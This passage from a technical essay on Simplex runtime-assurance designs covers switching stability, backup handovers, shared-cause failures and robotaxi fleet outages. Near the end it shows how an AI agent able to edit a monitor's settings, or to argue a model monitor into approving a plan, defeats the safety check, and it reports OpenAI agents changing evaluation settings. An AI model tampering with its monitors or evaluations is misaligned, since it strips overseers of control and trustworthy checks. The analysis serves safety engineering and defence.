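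A Simplex monitor that checks every command against the recoverable set prevents the worst of this. Suppose controller 1 is the backup and its recoverable set is an ellipse. The monitor stops controller 2 before the state leaves the ellipse, so the induction still holds and the machine stays within its safety constraints. But the machine may keep swinging out to the edge of the ellipse without settling, which is hard on its motors and on anyone inside.

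The danger is greater when engineers trust both controllers and therefore check neither. In *Studies in Hybrid Systems*, Branicky (1995) analysed a scheme common in aircraft that switches between two conventional controllers. Engineers had previously tested the stability of such schemes only in extensive simulations. Branicky proved it for a realistic set of cases, which apparently justified the designers' confidence, but the stability of each controller alone could not have shown that the switched system was stable.

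### Three remedies and their conditions

The first remedy is a *common Lyapunov function*, a single energy-like function V that decreases under both controllers, so no switching pattern can make it rise. For linear controllers and V = xᵀPx, a single matrix P must make PAᵢ + AᵢᵀP negative definite for every controller i. Lin and Antsaklis (2009) note in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems* that such a P always exists if the controllers are stable and their matrices commute (A₁A₂ = A₂A₁). No such P exists for the pair above, because alternating between them can make the state diverge.

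Switching can be safe even when no P can be found. One of Lin and Antsaklis's examples amounts to a damped cart on a spring whose stiffness jumps between 0.06 and 1.94. No single P works, but the cart settles under any switching pattern because a more complicated common function exists.

Testing many switching patterns isn't a reliable substitute for a proof either. With two state variables, testing constant and repeating patterns is enough. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) shows that larger systems can settle under every repeating pattern without being stable under all patterns.

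The second remedy is a *dwell time*, a minimum time between switches. In the example, V₁ = 10x₁² + x₂² falls as e^(−2t) under controller 1, and V₂ = x₁² + 10x₂² does the same under controller 2. Neither function is ever more than ten times the other, so a switch can raise the energy that matters by a factor of ten at most. A controller that stays in charge for τ seconds reduces its own energy by a factor of e^(2τ). The reduction outweighs the increase if e^(2τ) > 10, which means

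τ > ½ ln 10 ≈ 1.15 seconds.

This limit is hardly cautious at all. Switching every 23 quarter turns, or 1.14 seconds, still makes the distance grow by 0.9% per switch.

*Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Branicky, 1993) gives a more flexible condition that a monitor could check at each switch. Each controller has its own energy function. Before a controller takes over again, its function must be no higher than when that controller last gave up control. In the example, controller 1's function, V₁, is 9.05 when controller 1 gives up control and 820 when the state next reaches the x₁-axis, so controller 1 may not take over there. A quarter turn later, V₁ has fallen to 7.4, so controller 1 may take over again.

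All these conditions assume that every controller involved is stable, which nobody has shown for a neural network. They apply fully to switching among trusted backups, such as the delivery robot's two backup settings. For the advanced controller, they are only a guide to reducing needless switching, and the safety guarantee still comes from the monitor's check.

The third remedy, a one-way switch, needs no such assumption. Once the monitor switches to the backup, it never switches back, so the machine stays under one stable controller and alternation is impossible. The only condition is that the switch happens in a recoverable state. The machine then loses the advanced controller's performance for the rest of the mission.

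### When there is no time to dwell

A minimum time between switches can prevent a switch to the backup controller when it is most needed. Suppose a monitor has just returned a car to its neural network at 20 m/s, and the network immediately accelerates towards a wall. If the network must stay in charge for 1.15 seconds, the car covers at least 23 metres before the monitor may brake.

Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, warn that forcing a nonlinear system to wait before switching controllers can lead to *finite escape*, in which the state grows without limit in a finite time. For example, a state that starts at 1 and follows ẋ = x² reaches infinity after one second. A rule that kept that controller active for 1.15 seconds would switch too late, however good the next controller was.

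Simplex designs usually apply the dwell time only to the return from the backup. The monitor in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* switches to the backup at once, but lets the neural network resume only after the backup has run for 12.45 seconds. That number comes from 1,190,700 simulations of the backup, with 11,907 starting states on each of 100 random paths. It is the longest the backup took to settle on the path from any state in the region where the monitor relies on it.

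The robot had to stay within one metre of its path. On a square track, with 30 simulations for each controller, the results were:

| Controller | Farthest from path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained network alone | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| Fully trained network with Simplex | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
| Poorly trained network alone | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
| Poorly trained network with Simplex | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |
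| Backup alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |

Simplex kept the robot within the limit with both networks, but with the better network the robot was hardly faster than with the backup alone, and it strayed farther. The dwell time of 12.45 seconds is a likely cause. At 0.5 m/s the robot travels about 6 metres in that time, and the straight sides of the track were only 7.5 or 10 metres long. After a handover at a corner, the backup drove most of the next straight, where the network would have been useful. On a gently curving track that rarely triggered the backup, the robot kept almost all of the network's speed.

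The 12.45 seconds isn't a guaranteed maximum either. The same simulations predicted that the robot would never stray more than 0.681 metres, but it strayed 0.936 metres on the square track, because the corners were sharper than anything in the random paths.

An *average dwell time* is less restrictive because it allows a few quick switches as long as they are rare over a longer period. Hespanha and Morse limit the number of switches in any period of length t to N₀ + t/τ, where τ is the average dwell time and N₀ allows for short bursts. They prove that a switched system of stable linear controllers is stable for any N₀ if τ is long enough.

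Stability in this sense still allows large temporary swings. With N₀ = 5 and τ = 2 seconds, the pair of controllers above always settles. But these values also permit five switches in a quarter of a second, which could multiply the distance from the resting point by almost 250 before the system settles. A machine near a wall needs a limit on the size of the swing as well as a guarantee that the machine will settle.

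### Jumps in the command

The vehicle in the first example was accelerating at 2 m/s² when the monitor applied the brakes at 5 m/s², so its acceleration changed by 7 m/s² within one 50-millisecond cycle. Real brakes smooth out the change a little, but a standing passenger would probably fall over.

Mehmood and colleagues saw a similar effect when they simulated a *microgrid*, a small electricity network that can run independently. As the voltage approached its upper limit, the monitor switched to the backup controller, which reduced the voltage, and the monitor then switched back. Each switch, in either direction, caused a sudden change in voltage. The voltage stayed within its limits throughout, which satisfied the design's safety rule, but the rule didn't limit how fast the voltage could change.

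One way to prevent jumps in the command is to let the controllers set its rate of change. Hespanha and Morse do this in their adaptive control design, where an integrator after the switch adds up the selected controller's output to produce the command, so the command stays continuous even if that output jumps at a switch.

The monitor can also blend the two controllers' commands, gradually shifting the weight from one to the other. This lengthens the stopping distance. If the car at 20 m/s moves smoothly from accelerating at 2 m/s² to braking at 5 m/s² over half a second, it needs 47 metres to stop, instead of 40 with an immediate switch. A monitor that blends must therefore start 7 metres earlier, just as it would to allow for a delay.

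Near the edge of the recoverable set, even a small weight on the advanced controller can be too much. At the edge, the car needs full braking, and a blend of 90% backup and 10% acceleration slows it at only 4.3 m/s². The backup must therefore have full control by the time the car reaches the edge.

Blending doesn't solve the problem of alternation either. A fixed half-and-half blend of the two controllers in the standard example is stable, because the average of their matrices gives a circular spiral that always shrinks. But a blend whose weights swing back and forth quickly behaves almost like hard switching and can diverge in the same way. Lin and Antsaklis report that, for linear systems, a set of controllers is stable under every pattern of hard switching if and only if it is stable under every changing blend.

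*Instability in the Simplest Class of Continuous Switched Linear Systems* finds that a switched system can be unstable even when both of its parts are stable and their rules of motion agree wherever the switch happens, so that nothing jumps.

Switching gradually, by blending the two controllers' outputs, is sensible whenever there is time. Returning control to the advanced controller is never urgent, so it can always be gradual. An early, precautionary handover to the backup can be gradual too, but a handover at the edge of the recoverable set has to be immediate.

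### Old values in the backup controller's memory

In the safety proof, the backup's command β(x) depends only on the machine's present state. Many practical controllers also use stored values, commonly the accumulated error, which helps them correct for a steady disturbance such as a heavy load.

Suppose a drone's backup controller commands a vertical acceleration of −(e + 2v + 0.1S), where e is the height above its target, v is the vertical speed, and S is the sum of e over time. The advanced controller flies the drone half a metre above that target for a minute. The backup is running but has no influence on the drone, so S grows to 30 metre-seconds. At the handover, the drone needs to descend only half a metre, but the stored error adds 3 m/s² of downward acceleration. The drone sinks about 2.5 metres below the target before it recovers, far enough to hit a roof that was 2 metres below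 it at the handover.

Resetting S to zero at the handover prevents this, but it also discards anything useful in the stored value, such as a correction for the drone's load. Engineers often use *bumpless transfer* instead, which keeps adjusting the stored value so that the backup's output matches the command in use. This works well for routine handovers, but in an emergency it makes the backup start with the command that the monitor has just rejected.

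The proof can cover a backup with memory if the designer counts the stored values as part of the state. For the drone, the recoverable set would contain combinations of height, speed and S, and the monitor would hand over earlier when S was large. Each stored value adds a dimension to the set, which makes it harder to calculate. A backup controller with no memory is simpler to verify and has no stored values that can go out of date.

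### Giving control back

According to Phan and colleagues, when the advanced controller issued an unrecoverable command, the original Simplex designs disabled it until a person enabled it again. This made sense for software upgrades, because a new module that issued such a command was probably faulty and an engineer needed to look at it.

When a neural network drives well except in a few unusual states, leaving it off for the rest of the trip wastes most of its value, but returning control to it unchanged risks the same mistake. Neural Simplex, designed by Phan and colleagues, addresses both problems by retraining the network while the backup controller drives and returning control only when a strict condition is met.

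The condition for returning has to be stricter than the condition for staying in control, or the controllers would alternate at the boundary. (Black-Box Simplex has no separate condition and returns control whenever a new plan passes its check.) Phan and colleagues use two versions:

- The monitor simulates the machine under the network, for example for ten steps, and returns control only if it would not have to intervene in that time.
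- The monitor returns control when the machine is far enough from the states in which it would intervene.

In one simulation, the distance rule is applied to a rover that has to reach a target among obstacles. When the rover is moving at its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the monitor intervenes if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 metres. It returns control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The extra 40 centimetres guarantee at least four steps, or 0.4 seconds, without another intervention.

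This rule makes the backup controller more complicated. A rover that just stopped half a metre from an obstacle would never meet the condition for returning control to the network. The backup therefore brakes, picks a safe direction at random, turns, and drives that way until the network can take over or it has to brake again. Because the network gets control back, the backup doesn't have to perform the whole mission well, and Phan and colleagues argue that this makes it simpler. It still has to get the machine to a place where the network can resume.

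#### Retraining while the backup drives

While the backup controls the machine, the network runs in *shadow mode*, where it keeps proposing commands but the machine doesn't carry them out. The software simulates one step of each proposed command and calculates the reward it would have received. For the rover, the reward is −20,000 for a command that would trigger the monitor and 10,000 for reaching the target. The network trains on these simulated results. Adding random variation to the proposed commands helped, as did reusing data from the network's original training.

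The network never trains on the backup's commands. Phan and colleagues tested this choice on an inverted pendulum with two learning algorithms. Networks that trained on the backup's replacement commands produced an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while networks that trained on their own rejected commands, with a penalty, produced none. Hamilton and colleagues found that pendulum agents trained without a penalty also did well, so the effect probably depends on details of the training.

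The rover made 10,000 runs, and the monitor intervened in 456 of them. The backup was in control for 70,974 steps, which gave the same number of retraining updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the monitor or the backup, from the same 1,000 starting points each time:

| Outcome | Before retraining | After about 71,000 retraining updates | After 3 million more updates of ordinary training |
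|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable command | 100 | 8 | 78 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 | 43 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 | 879 |

Retraining improved the network far more than a much larger amount of ordinary training did, because it concentrated on the states where the network made mistakes. But the improvement wasn't steady, and after 20,000 updates the network's average reward was slightly lower than at the start. A network can therefore get worse for a while even as the monitor keeps giving it control. This is acceptable only because the monitor still checks every command.

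The second case study was an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin is dangerous, and the device can't take it back, so the backup controller just turns the pump off. Phan and colleagues deliberately stopped the network's training early. Before retraining it reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs, and afterwards in none. In the 10,000 runs with the monitor, the backup took over in 250 of the first 400 and never again. (The paper gives the number of retraining updates as 61, which is hard to reconcile with 250 handovers, since each should have produced at least one.)

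These results show that returning control can be worthwhile, but they all come from simulations. The rover's obstacles stayed in the same places during training, retraining and testing, and the retraining used the same model of the machine as the tests. If that model were wrong, the network would learn the wrong behaviour. Phan and colleagues do not guarantee how much the network will improve, and they leave statistical bounds for future work.

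The choice of return condition can't affect safety in the model, but on a real machine every return makes another handover possible, with another jolt and another chance of out-of-date memory. A one-way design avoids this repeated risk because it hands over at most once per mission.

### Several machines at once

Suppose two cars drive side by side with an empty lane between them, and each car's backup plan is to swerve into that lane. Each plan is safe as long as the other car stays in its own lane. If one car swerves, the other no longer has a safe backup. If both swerve at once, they collide, even though each car's monitor had approved its plan as safe.

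A central computer could prevent this by choosing all the commands together. The Distributed Simplex Architecture of Mehmood and colleagues avoids the need for one by splitting each shared constraint in half. If two robots must together slow their approach by at least 4 m/s², each must contribute at least 2 m/s², whatever the other does.

Each robot has its own advanced controller, backup and monitor. For each neighbour, the monitor calculates a safety margin from the distance between the two robots and how fast they are closing. It switches to the backup if the worst possible commands could use up that margin within one cycle. Both robots calculate the same margin, so when it gets too small, they switch in the same cycle. The backup then chooses the command that improves safety fastest while satisfying its half of every constraint, and gives most weight to the nearest danger.

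This explains the design's assumptions. The robots must be identical, because a robot that could brake at only 1 m/s² couldn't contribute its half, even if the other could brake harder than it needed to. They must also measure their neighbours' positions and speeds exactly, or one robot might switch while the other continued under its advanced controller. The analysis also assumes that all the robots run their checks at the same moment, though Mehmood and colleagues say this assumption can be relaxed.

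The proof has a gap when a robot has more than one neighbour. It treats the group as recoverable if every pair is recoverable, and assumes that each backup can find a command that satisfies all its constraints. In the flocking test described below, robots had to stay 2 units apart and could accelerate or brake at up to 5 units per second squared. Suppose one robot is at rest and two others approach it from opposite sides at 2.5 units per second, each 2.35 units away. With only one neighbour, the middle robot could back away while the other braked, so each pair is recoverable. But it can't back away from both. If it stays where it is, the others come within about 1.7 units before they stop, and dodging sideways doesn't add enough distance to keep them 2 units apart.

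Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in simulation. In one test, 15 robots had to form a moving flock by following three rules: keep some distance, stay together and match speeds. With these rules alone, robots came too close to each other several times before the flock settled after about 40 seconds. With Distributed Simplex, no pair came too close, the flock settled after about 18 seconds, and each robot spent an average of 2.47% of the time under its backup controller. In another test, four robots on collision courses passed through a series of waypoints and kept the required distance.

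The small share of time under the backup is encouraging because it suggests that the design rarely interferes. But Mehmood and colleagues report only one simulated run of each test with the design in place, and a robot trapped between two others may be too rare to appear in so few runs. To close the gap in the proof, the monitor would have to check that a robot can satisfy all its neighbours' constraints at once, and intervene while the robot still can.

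## When the fallback cannot take over

A sound backup controller can still be unable to act if the event that made the advanced controller fail also disabled the backup. Premise 6 excludes this case with the assumption that nothing on the advanced controller's side can disable the monitor, the switch or the backup. Engineers call one event that disables two supposedly separate parts a *shared cause*. Examples are an operating system crash, a blinded sensor, a jammed brake, an attack or a power cut.

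### The arithmetic of shared causes

Suppose an advanced controller fails dangerously once per 1,000 hours, and its backup fails to respond on 1 demand in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both happen together about once per million hours. Now suppose that 5% of the advanced controller's failures also disable the backup, perhaps by crashing the computer that runs both. The chance that the backup is missing when needed becomes

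5% + 95% × 0.1% ≈ 5.1%,

and a double failure happens about once per 20,000 hours.

| Share of failures that also disable the backup | Backup's own failure rate | Time between double failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 hours |
| 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 19,600 hours |
| 5% | 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 hours |
| 0.5% | 1 in 1,000 | 167,000 hours |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 500,000 hours |

Making the backup ten times as reliable gains almost nothing while the shared cause remains. Separating the two controllers better gains a great deal.

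The shared fraction is hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 0.1%, engineers would need about 3,000 failures of the advanced controller without a single shared one. At one failure per 1,000 hours, that takes 3 million hours. In practice they have to argue from the design, by tracing everything the two controllers have in common. (The earlier bound for the seven premises adds probabilities instead of multiplying them, so it doesn't need independence.)

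### Ariane 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. It carried two units with identical hardware and software for measuring its motion, one active and one on standby. The inquiry board chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions published its findings that July.

The units' software came from Ariane 4. It converted a value related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the value overflowed and the software shut the unit down. The standby unit failed first. The active unit failed for the same reason one 72-millisecond data cycle later, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. The computer read the active unit's error message as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

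Shutting down a faulty unit and switching to an identical spare helps only if the fault is a broken part, because the spare has the same design mistakes. The inquiry board traced the shutdown rule to the Ariane programme's habit of considering only random hardware failures. The calculation that overflowed served no purpose after lift-off.

Ariane 5's backup ran the same code as the primary system and failed too. A Simplex backup with different, simpler code might have survived. But different code protects only against mistakes in the code. If engineers had designed both programs for Ariane 4's trajectory, both could have failed on Ariane 5.

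### When both controllers share a computer

Abdi and colleagues' design handles a crash of the shared operating system by restarting the computer when an essential task is late. Each essential task records its finishing time in memory that survives a restart. A checking task reads these records and resets a hardware timer only if the essential tasks finished on time. The computer restarts if the timer runs out, so a crash that stops the checking task also leads to a restart. The computer then reloads its software from a read-only copy, looks up which tasks were unfinished and runs them again.

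Repeating that work can cause a missed deadline. Abdi and colleagues give an example with three tasks that must complete 1, 2 and 4 units of processor time in every 3, 8 and 22 units, respectively. Normally the longest task finishes at time 12. If the computer restarts just before time 10, that task loses the three units of work it has done. Even if the restart takes no time, the task still needs one more unit at its deadline, time 22. The processor therefore needs enough spare capacity to redo interrupted work.

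Abdi and colleagues derive tests for whether a set of tasks has that capacity, and compare scheduling methods in a simulator. This is good evidence about timing, but it doesn't show how a real machine behaves during a restart. The analysis also requires a minimum time between faults. A restart clears corrupted memory, but if the input that caused a crash is still there, the software crashes again. An overflow like Ariane's would have happened again after every restart.

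A program can also starve the backup without crashing anything. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems*, tested this on a small drone with a four-core Raspberry Pi. The advanced controller ran in a *container*, a sealed-off environment within the operating system, and had one core to itself. The monitor and the backup ran outside it. The researchers then played the part of an attacker inside the container:

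- **Memory overload.** A program read or wrote a large array as fast as it could. Without further protection the drone drifted and crashed, because the cores were separate but shared the connection to memory. When a tool limited each core's memory use, the drone wobbled briefly and recovered.
- **Message flood.** A program flooded the port through which the backup's side received motor commands. The drone flew in widening circles until it tilted too far from its intended attitude. The monitor then closed the port and switched to the backup, which steadied the drone.
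- **Silence.** The attacker shut down the advanced controller in flight. The monitor noticed that commands had stopped arriving and switched to the backup.

The memory test is the most informative of the three because the backup failed even though it had its own processor cores. But the monitor switched when the drone's attitude error passed a threshold, and nobody had shown that the backup could recover from every state below that threshold. The result also depends on the assumption that an attacker can't escape from the container. All containers on a computer share one operating-system kernel, and the drone ran ordinary Linux because no autopilot hardware worked with a verified operating system.

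A hypervisor gives stronger separation, because each side has its own operating system. In the design of Nesti and colleagues, the hypervisor also watches both sides from outside, where malicious software running inside them can't interfere. If one side starts to behave abnormally, the hypervisor can shut it down and restore a trusted copy. The neural network's side has no direct control of the motors, so an attacker who takes it over can only send bad commands, which the monitor checks anyway.

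| Design | What the controllers still share | What can still disable both |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | Processor and operating system | A fault that returns after each restart |
| Container | Kernel, memory and power | A kernel fault or an escape from the container |
| Hypervisor | Chip, hypervisor and power | A fault in the chip or the hypervisor |
| Separate computers | Sensors and actuators | A wrong measurement or a jammed actuator |

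Separate computers add size, weight and power consumption, which small robots can't always accommodate. The earlier arithmetic is also useless for any of these designs when there is an attacker. Accidents strike the two controllers in random order, but an attacker can disable the backup first and then misuse the advanced controller.

Failed actuators are worse in one respect, because software cannot replace a brake. If a car's only braking system fails, neither the main controller nor the backup can stop the car. Two separate brake circuits help only if the monitor plans for losing one. Suppose each circuit provides half of the car's maximum deceleration of 5 m/s², and the car can see 40 metres ahead. With both circuits, it can stop within that distance from 20 m/s. To ensure it can still stop with one, the monitor must limit its speed to about 14 m/s.

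### When the monitor shares the danger's hiding place

A monitor that gets its list of obstacles from the advanced controller's neural network will miss every obstacle that the network misses. The separate detector in Perception Simplex avoids this by finding obstacles geometrically in measurements from a lidar, a laser distance sensor. According to Bansal and colleagues, this detector is guaranteed to find an obstacle of height y at distance x if

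y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm.

The guarantee therefore limits how fast the car can safely drive. If k is 0.02 and b is 0.2 metres, the detector is guaranteed to detect a 60-centimetre obstacle only within 20 metres. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² without delay can stop in that distance if it is travelling at no more than about 14 m/s.

Because the separate detector has no lane information, the car drives cautiously and may brake for an obstacle beside the road. Synergistic Simplex avoids this by letting the safety layer use some of the neural network's output. Certification standards normally forbid this sharing, and Bansal and colleagues work out when it is acceptable. They model the software as a graph whose arrows show where information, and possibly faults, can pass.

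They prove that the safety layer must not use anything that feeds into the neural obstacle detector. If a faulty image-processing step makes the neural detector miss a pedestrian, and the safety layer uses the same step, the fault may hide the pedestrian from the safety layer too. The 5% in the earlier arithmetic is the chance that it does. Without the shared step, that chance is zero in the model.

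Lane detection passes the test because it neither feeds into obstacle detection nor depends on it. The guarantee against a missed obstacle therefore still holds if the lanes are detected correctly. If lane and obstacle detection both fail, Synergistic Simplex is riskier than Perception Simplex, its predecessor. Suppose a lane fault misleads the car's planner 20% of the time and the safety layer 50% of the time, and a missed obstacle misleads the planner 90% of the time. With both faults present, the chance of an unsafe action is 92% without a safety layer, 20% with Perception Simplex and 56% with Synergistic Simplex.

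Bansal and colleagues regard this as acceptable because neither design guarantees safety when lane detection fails. It is harder to say how often the two faults occur together. The graph shows that one fault doesn't cause the other, but not that they rarely coincide. The paper's definition of independence requires only that neither function feeds into the other, and two functions that meet it can still have a common source. Here, lane and obstacle detection use the same cameras and lidar, and both outputs come from one end-to-end neural network, so low sun or heavy rain could spoil both at once.

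The simulated tests used ten runs for each design in each situation. When the neural network missed an obstacle in the car's lane, the car crashed in every run without a safety layer and in none with either safety layer. When the missed obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, the car never crashed, but it finished its route in only 10% of runs with Perception Simplex and 70% with the version that knew the lanes. In a separate simulator, the safety layer sent the obstacle's position back to a planner, and the car steered around the obstacle and finished in 29 of 39 runs.

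The new design is clearly less disruptive, but the researchers deliberately created the missed obstacles and assumed correct lane detection, working sensors and stationary obstacles. The tests therefore don't show what happens when a fault affects both functions, and even Perception Simplex fails if the lidar fails.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases, though, a car requests confirmation from a remote human, who is in effect part of the monitor, before it crosses. Its fallback is to wait until the reply comes.

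Waymo (2026) gave its account in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, and the city replied in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Waymo detects the first dark signals, and for hours its cars cross them without notable trouble |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
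| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 17:14 | The city dispatches an ambulance, which a stalled Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city gets its largest number of reports about driverless cars |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car couldn't proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve the car. Waymo points out that the total number of stops includes some with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* also reports that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000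 dark signals that day.

So the driving software mostly worked, but there were too few people to answer its requests for help. Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, who called the problem an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The company declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars or say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

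#### How a backlog forms

In a simple model, a generous staff can become far too small. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once an hour, and 20 assistants take 30 seconds per request. The cars send about 13 requests a minute, and the assistants can answer 40. If the cars ask independently, random variation will almost never push requests above 30 a minute, so the assistants seem to have plenty of spare time.

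In a blackout, suppose each car needs an answer after every 10 minutes of driving. If nobody had to wait, 800 cars would send 80 requests a minute. The queue grows until the cars spend so much time standing still that they send only 40. With N cars, μ answers a minute and Z minutes of driving between requests, the average wait settles at

N/μ − Z = 800/40 − 10 = 10 minutes.

Half the fleet is then standing still at any moment. With twice as many cars and the same staff, the wait would be 30 minutes. These invented numbers illustrate the general weakness of a fallback that a whole fleet shares. Its owner sizes it for failures that happen one at a time, but a shared cause makes the whole fleet need it at once. Identical software makes this worse, because cars that meet the same situation tend to send the same request.

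The other layers of help were overloaded for the same reason. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, totaling two hours and 36 minutes, and one caller was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. As a last option, police officers and firefighters could move the cars themselves, but 911 received 3,978 calls that day against an average of 2,785, and the fire department received 801 against an average of 507. Three or four layers of help look very reliable if their failures are independent, but here the power cut created extra work for all of them.

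#### What Waymo changed

Waymo says it adopted the confirmation rule out of caution when it began operating and is now adapting the rule to its current scale. An alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Waymo can also mark an area as blacked out so that its cars request confirmation less often.

In the model, reducing requests shortens the queue more effectively than hiring assistants. If each car sent a request every 30 minutes instead of every 10, the original 20 assistants could keep up. But the change also removes a human check from the crossings where Waymo once wanted one. The 7,000 successful crossings are some evidence that the cars don't need that check, though a human had confirmed an unknown number of them.

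A fix for dark traffic lights won't necessarily help in an earthquake, which could also block roads and cut communications. San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and exercises to test them. That seems right, because watching cars on ordinary days doesn't reveal the failures a fleet shares. Waymo had more than 2,500 cars across all its cities in December 2025 (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025) and 4,488 by November 2026 (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

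### Other stalled fleets in 2026

The closest parallel was in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, when at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the city's roads. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger who spent nearly two hours on a 20-minute journey, part of it stuck on an elevated ring road, and couldn't reach customer service. Police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars.

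Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had probably lost contact with the company's central system. If so, the failure in Wuhan differed from the one in San Francisco, where Waymo's cars could still reach the assistants but the assistants were too busy. More assistants would not then have helped in Wuhan, because a broken connection cuts off every car. Each car needs a way to reach a safe place by itself, and Zhu said the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside.

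China stopped issuing new robotaxi permits in April and ordered a safety review of the whole industry. Regulators resumed issuing them after the review ended in late June, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026).

In a later, smaller incident in San Francisco, heavy traffic after the 4 July fireworks trapped dozens of Waymo cars near the Presidio, and some ran out of battery and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. A car uses battery power while it waits with its systems running, so in a long enough traffic jam it will no longer have enough to drive away.

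*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars got stuck on flooded streets on 18 November. This time Waymo had followed the storm forecast and reduced its fleet beforehand, and it paused the service at around 11 a.m. Reducing the fleet before a foreseeable shared cause is sensible because it lowers N in the formula above, but a substation fire gives no warning that would allow this.

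### "Whatever the advanced controller commands"

The conclusion that the system is safe whatever the advanced controller commands depends on the assumption that this controller affects the world only through u, the command it sends to the monitor. The monitor's program, thresholds and model of the machine are fixed whatever the value of u.

This fairly describes a neural network whose only outputs are a steering angle and an acceleration, but not an AI agent that can run programs or edit files on the computer that holds the monitor's settings. Suppose one setting gives the car's braking strength as 5 m/s², and the agent changes it to 10. At 20 m/s, the monitor now calculates that the car can stop in 20 metres, when it needs 40. It waits until the wall is 20 metres away before switching to the backup, and the car hits the wall at about 14 m/s, even though the monitor followed its program in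 every cycle and the backup braked as hard as it could.

To put this in the notation of the proof, let m be the monitor's program and settings, and let e be everything the agent does besides sending its command. The monitor in the next cycle is m⁺ = G(m, e). The induction works only if

G(m, e) = m for every e within the agent's reach.

Otherwise a check that is sound in this cycle may be useless in the next. The condition rules out accidents as well as sabotage, because a bug that overwrites the wrong part of memory has the same effect as an agent that deliberately edits a threshold.

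In July 2026, OpenAI agents changed evaluation settings, according to a company statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026).

To protect the monitor, engineers could add "the monitor stays unchanged" to the safety rules and have the monitor reject any action that would break this rule. The monitor can check a steering command by simulating a few seconds of motion, but to check a program that the agent wants to run, it would have to predict what the program will do, and no algorithm can do that for every program. If it rejected every program it couldn't analyse, it would reject most useful ones.

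Isolating the monitor is more practical. It can run on its own computer from read-only memory, with a connection that carries only commands in a fixed format. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues hope to separate a model's capability from its authority, which works only if that authority doesn't let the model alter its monitor.

Even if the agent is perfectly isolated from the monitor, the monitor still receives its command, u. The proof requires the monitor's check to be sound for every possible u. A braking-distance calculation easily meets this requirement because an acceleration value cannot change how the calculation works. If u is a written plan and the monitor is a person or another language model, some unsafe plans may persuade the monitor that they are safe. The check then has to withstand the best argument the agent can produce, which is much harder to establish than soundness on ordinary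 examples.

Some useful jobs also conflict with isolation. An agent that writes software updates for a fleet of cars may write the next version of the cars' monitor. No check inside the car can guard against this, because the new monitor replaces the one that would do the checking. Before the update is installed, someone has to verify it with tools the agent can't change.

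## Whether the state after the switch stays safe

A backup controller can take over in time, smoothly and with all its equipment working, and still leave the machine somewhere dangerous. Premise 7 of the safety argument requires the state after the switch to stay safe for as long as needed, which depends on what happens next and whether someone comes to help.

### Forever, or until help comes

Most of the safety proofs rely on the machine ending in a state it can hold forever. The classical Simplex design, backup control barrier functions and model predictive shielding all end in an invariant set, and Black-Box Simplex repeats the last command of its stored plan indefinitely. Some guarantees only have to hold for a limited time. A shield with a fixed risk budget covers a task of known length, and the F-16's ground-collision system only has to protect the aircraft until it clears the terrain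 and the pilot can fly again.

Mehmood and colleagues give several examples of how a stored plan could end. A car could steer to the side of the road and stop, and a drone could fly to the nearest emergency landing site. A group of fixed-wing aircraft could fly in circles that don't cross, which would give people time to intervene. The model leaves out fuel, so the safety theorem treats this last plan as if the aircraft could circle forever.

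Adding fuel to the model changes the result. Let f be the fuel left and c the amount that one cycle of circling uses, so that

f⁺ = f − c,

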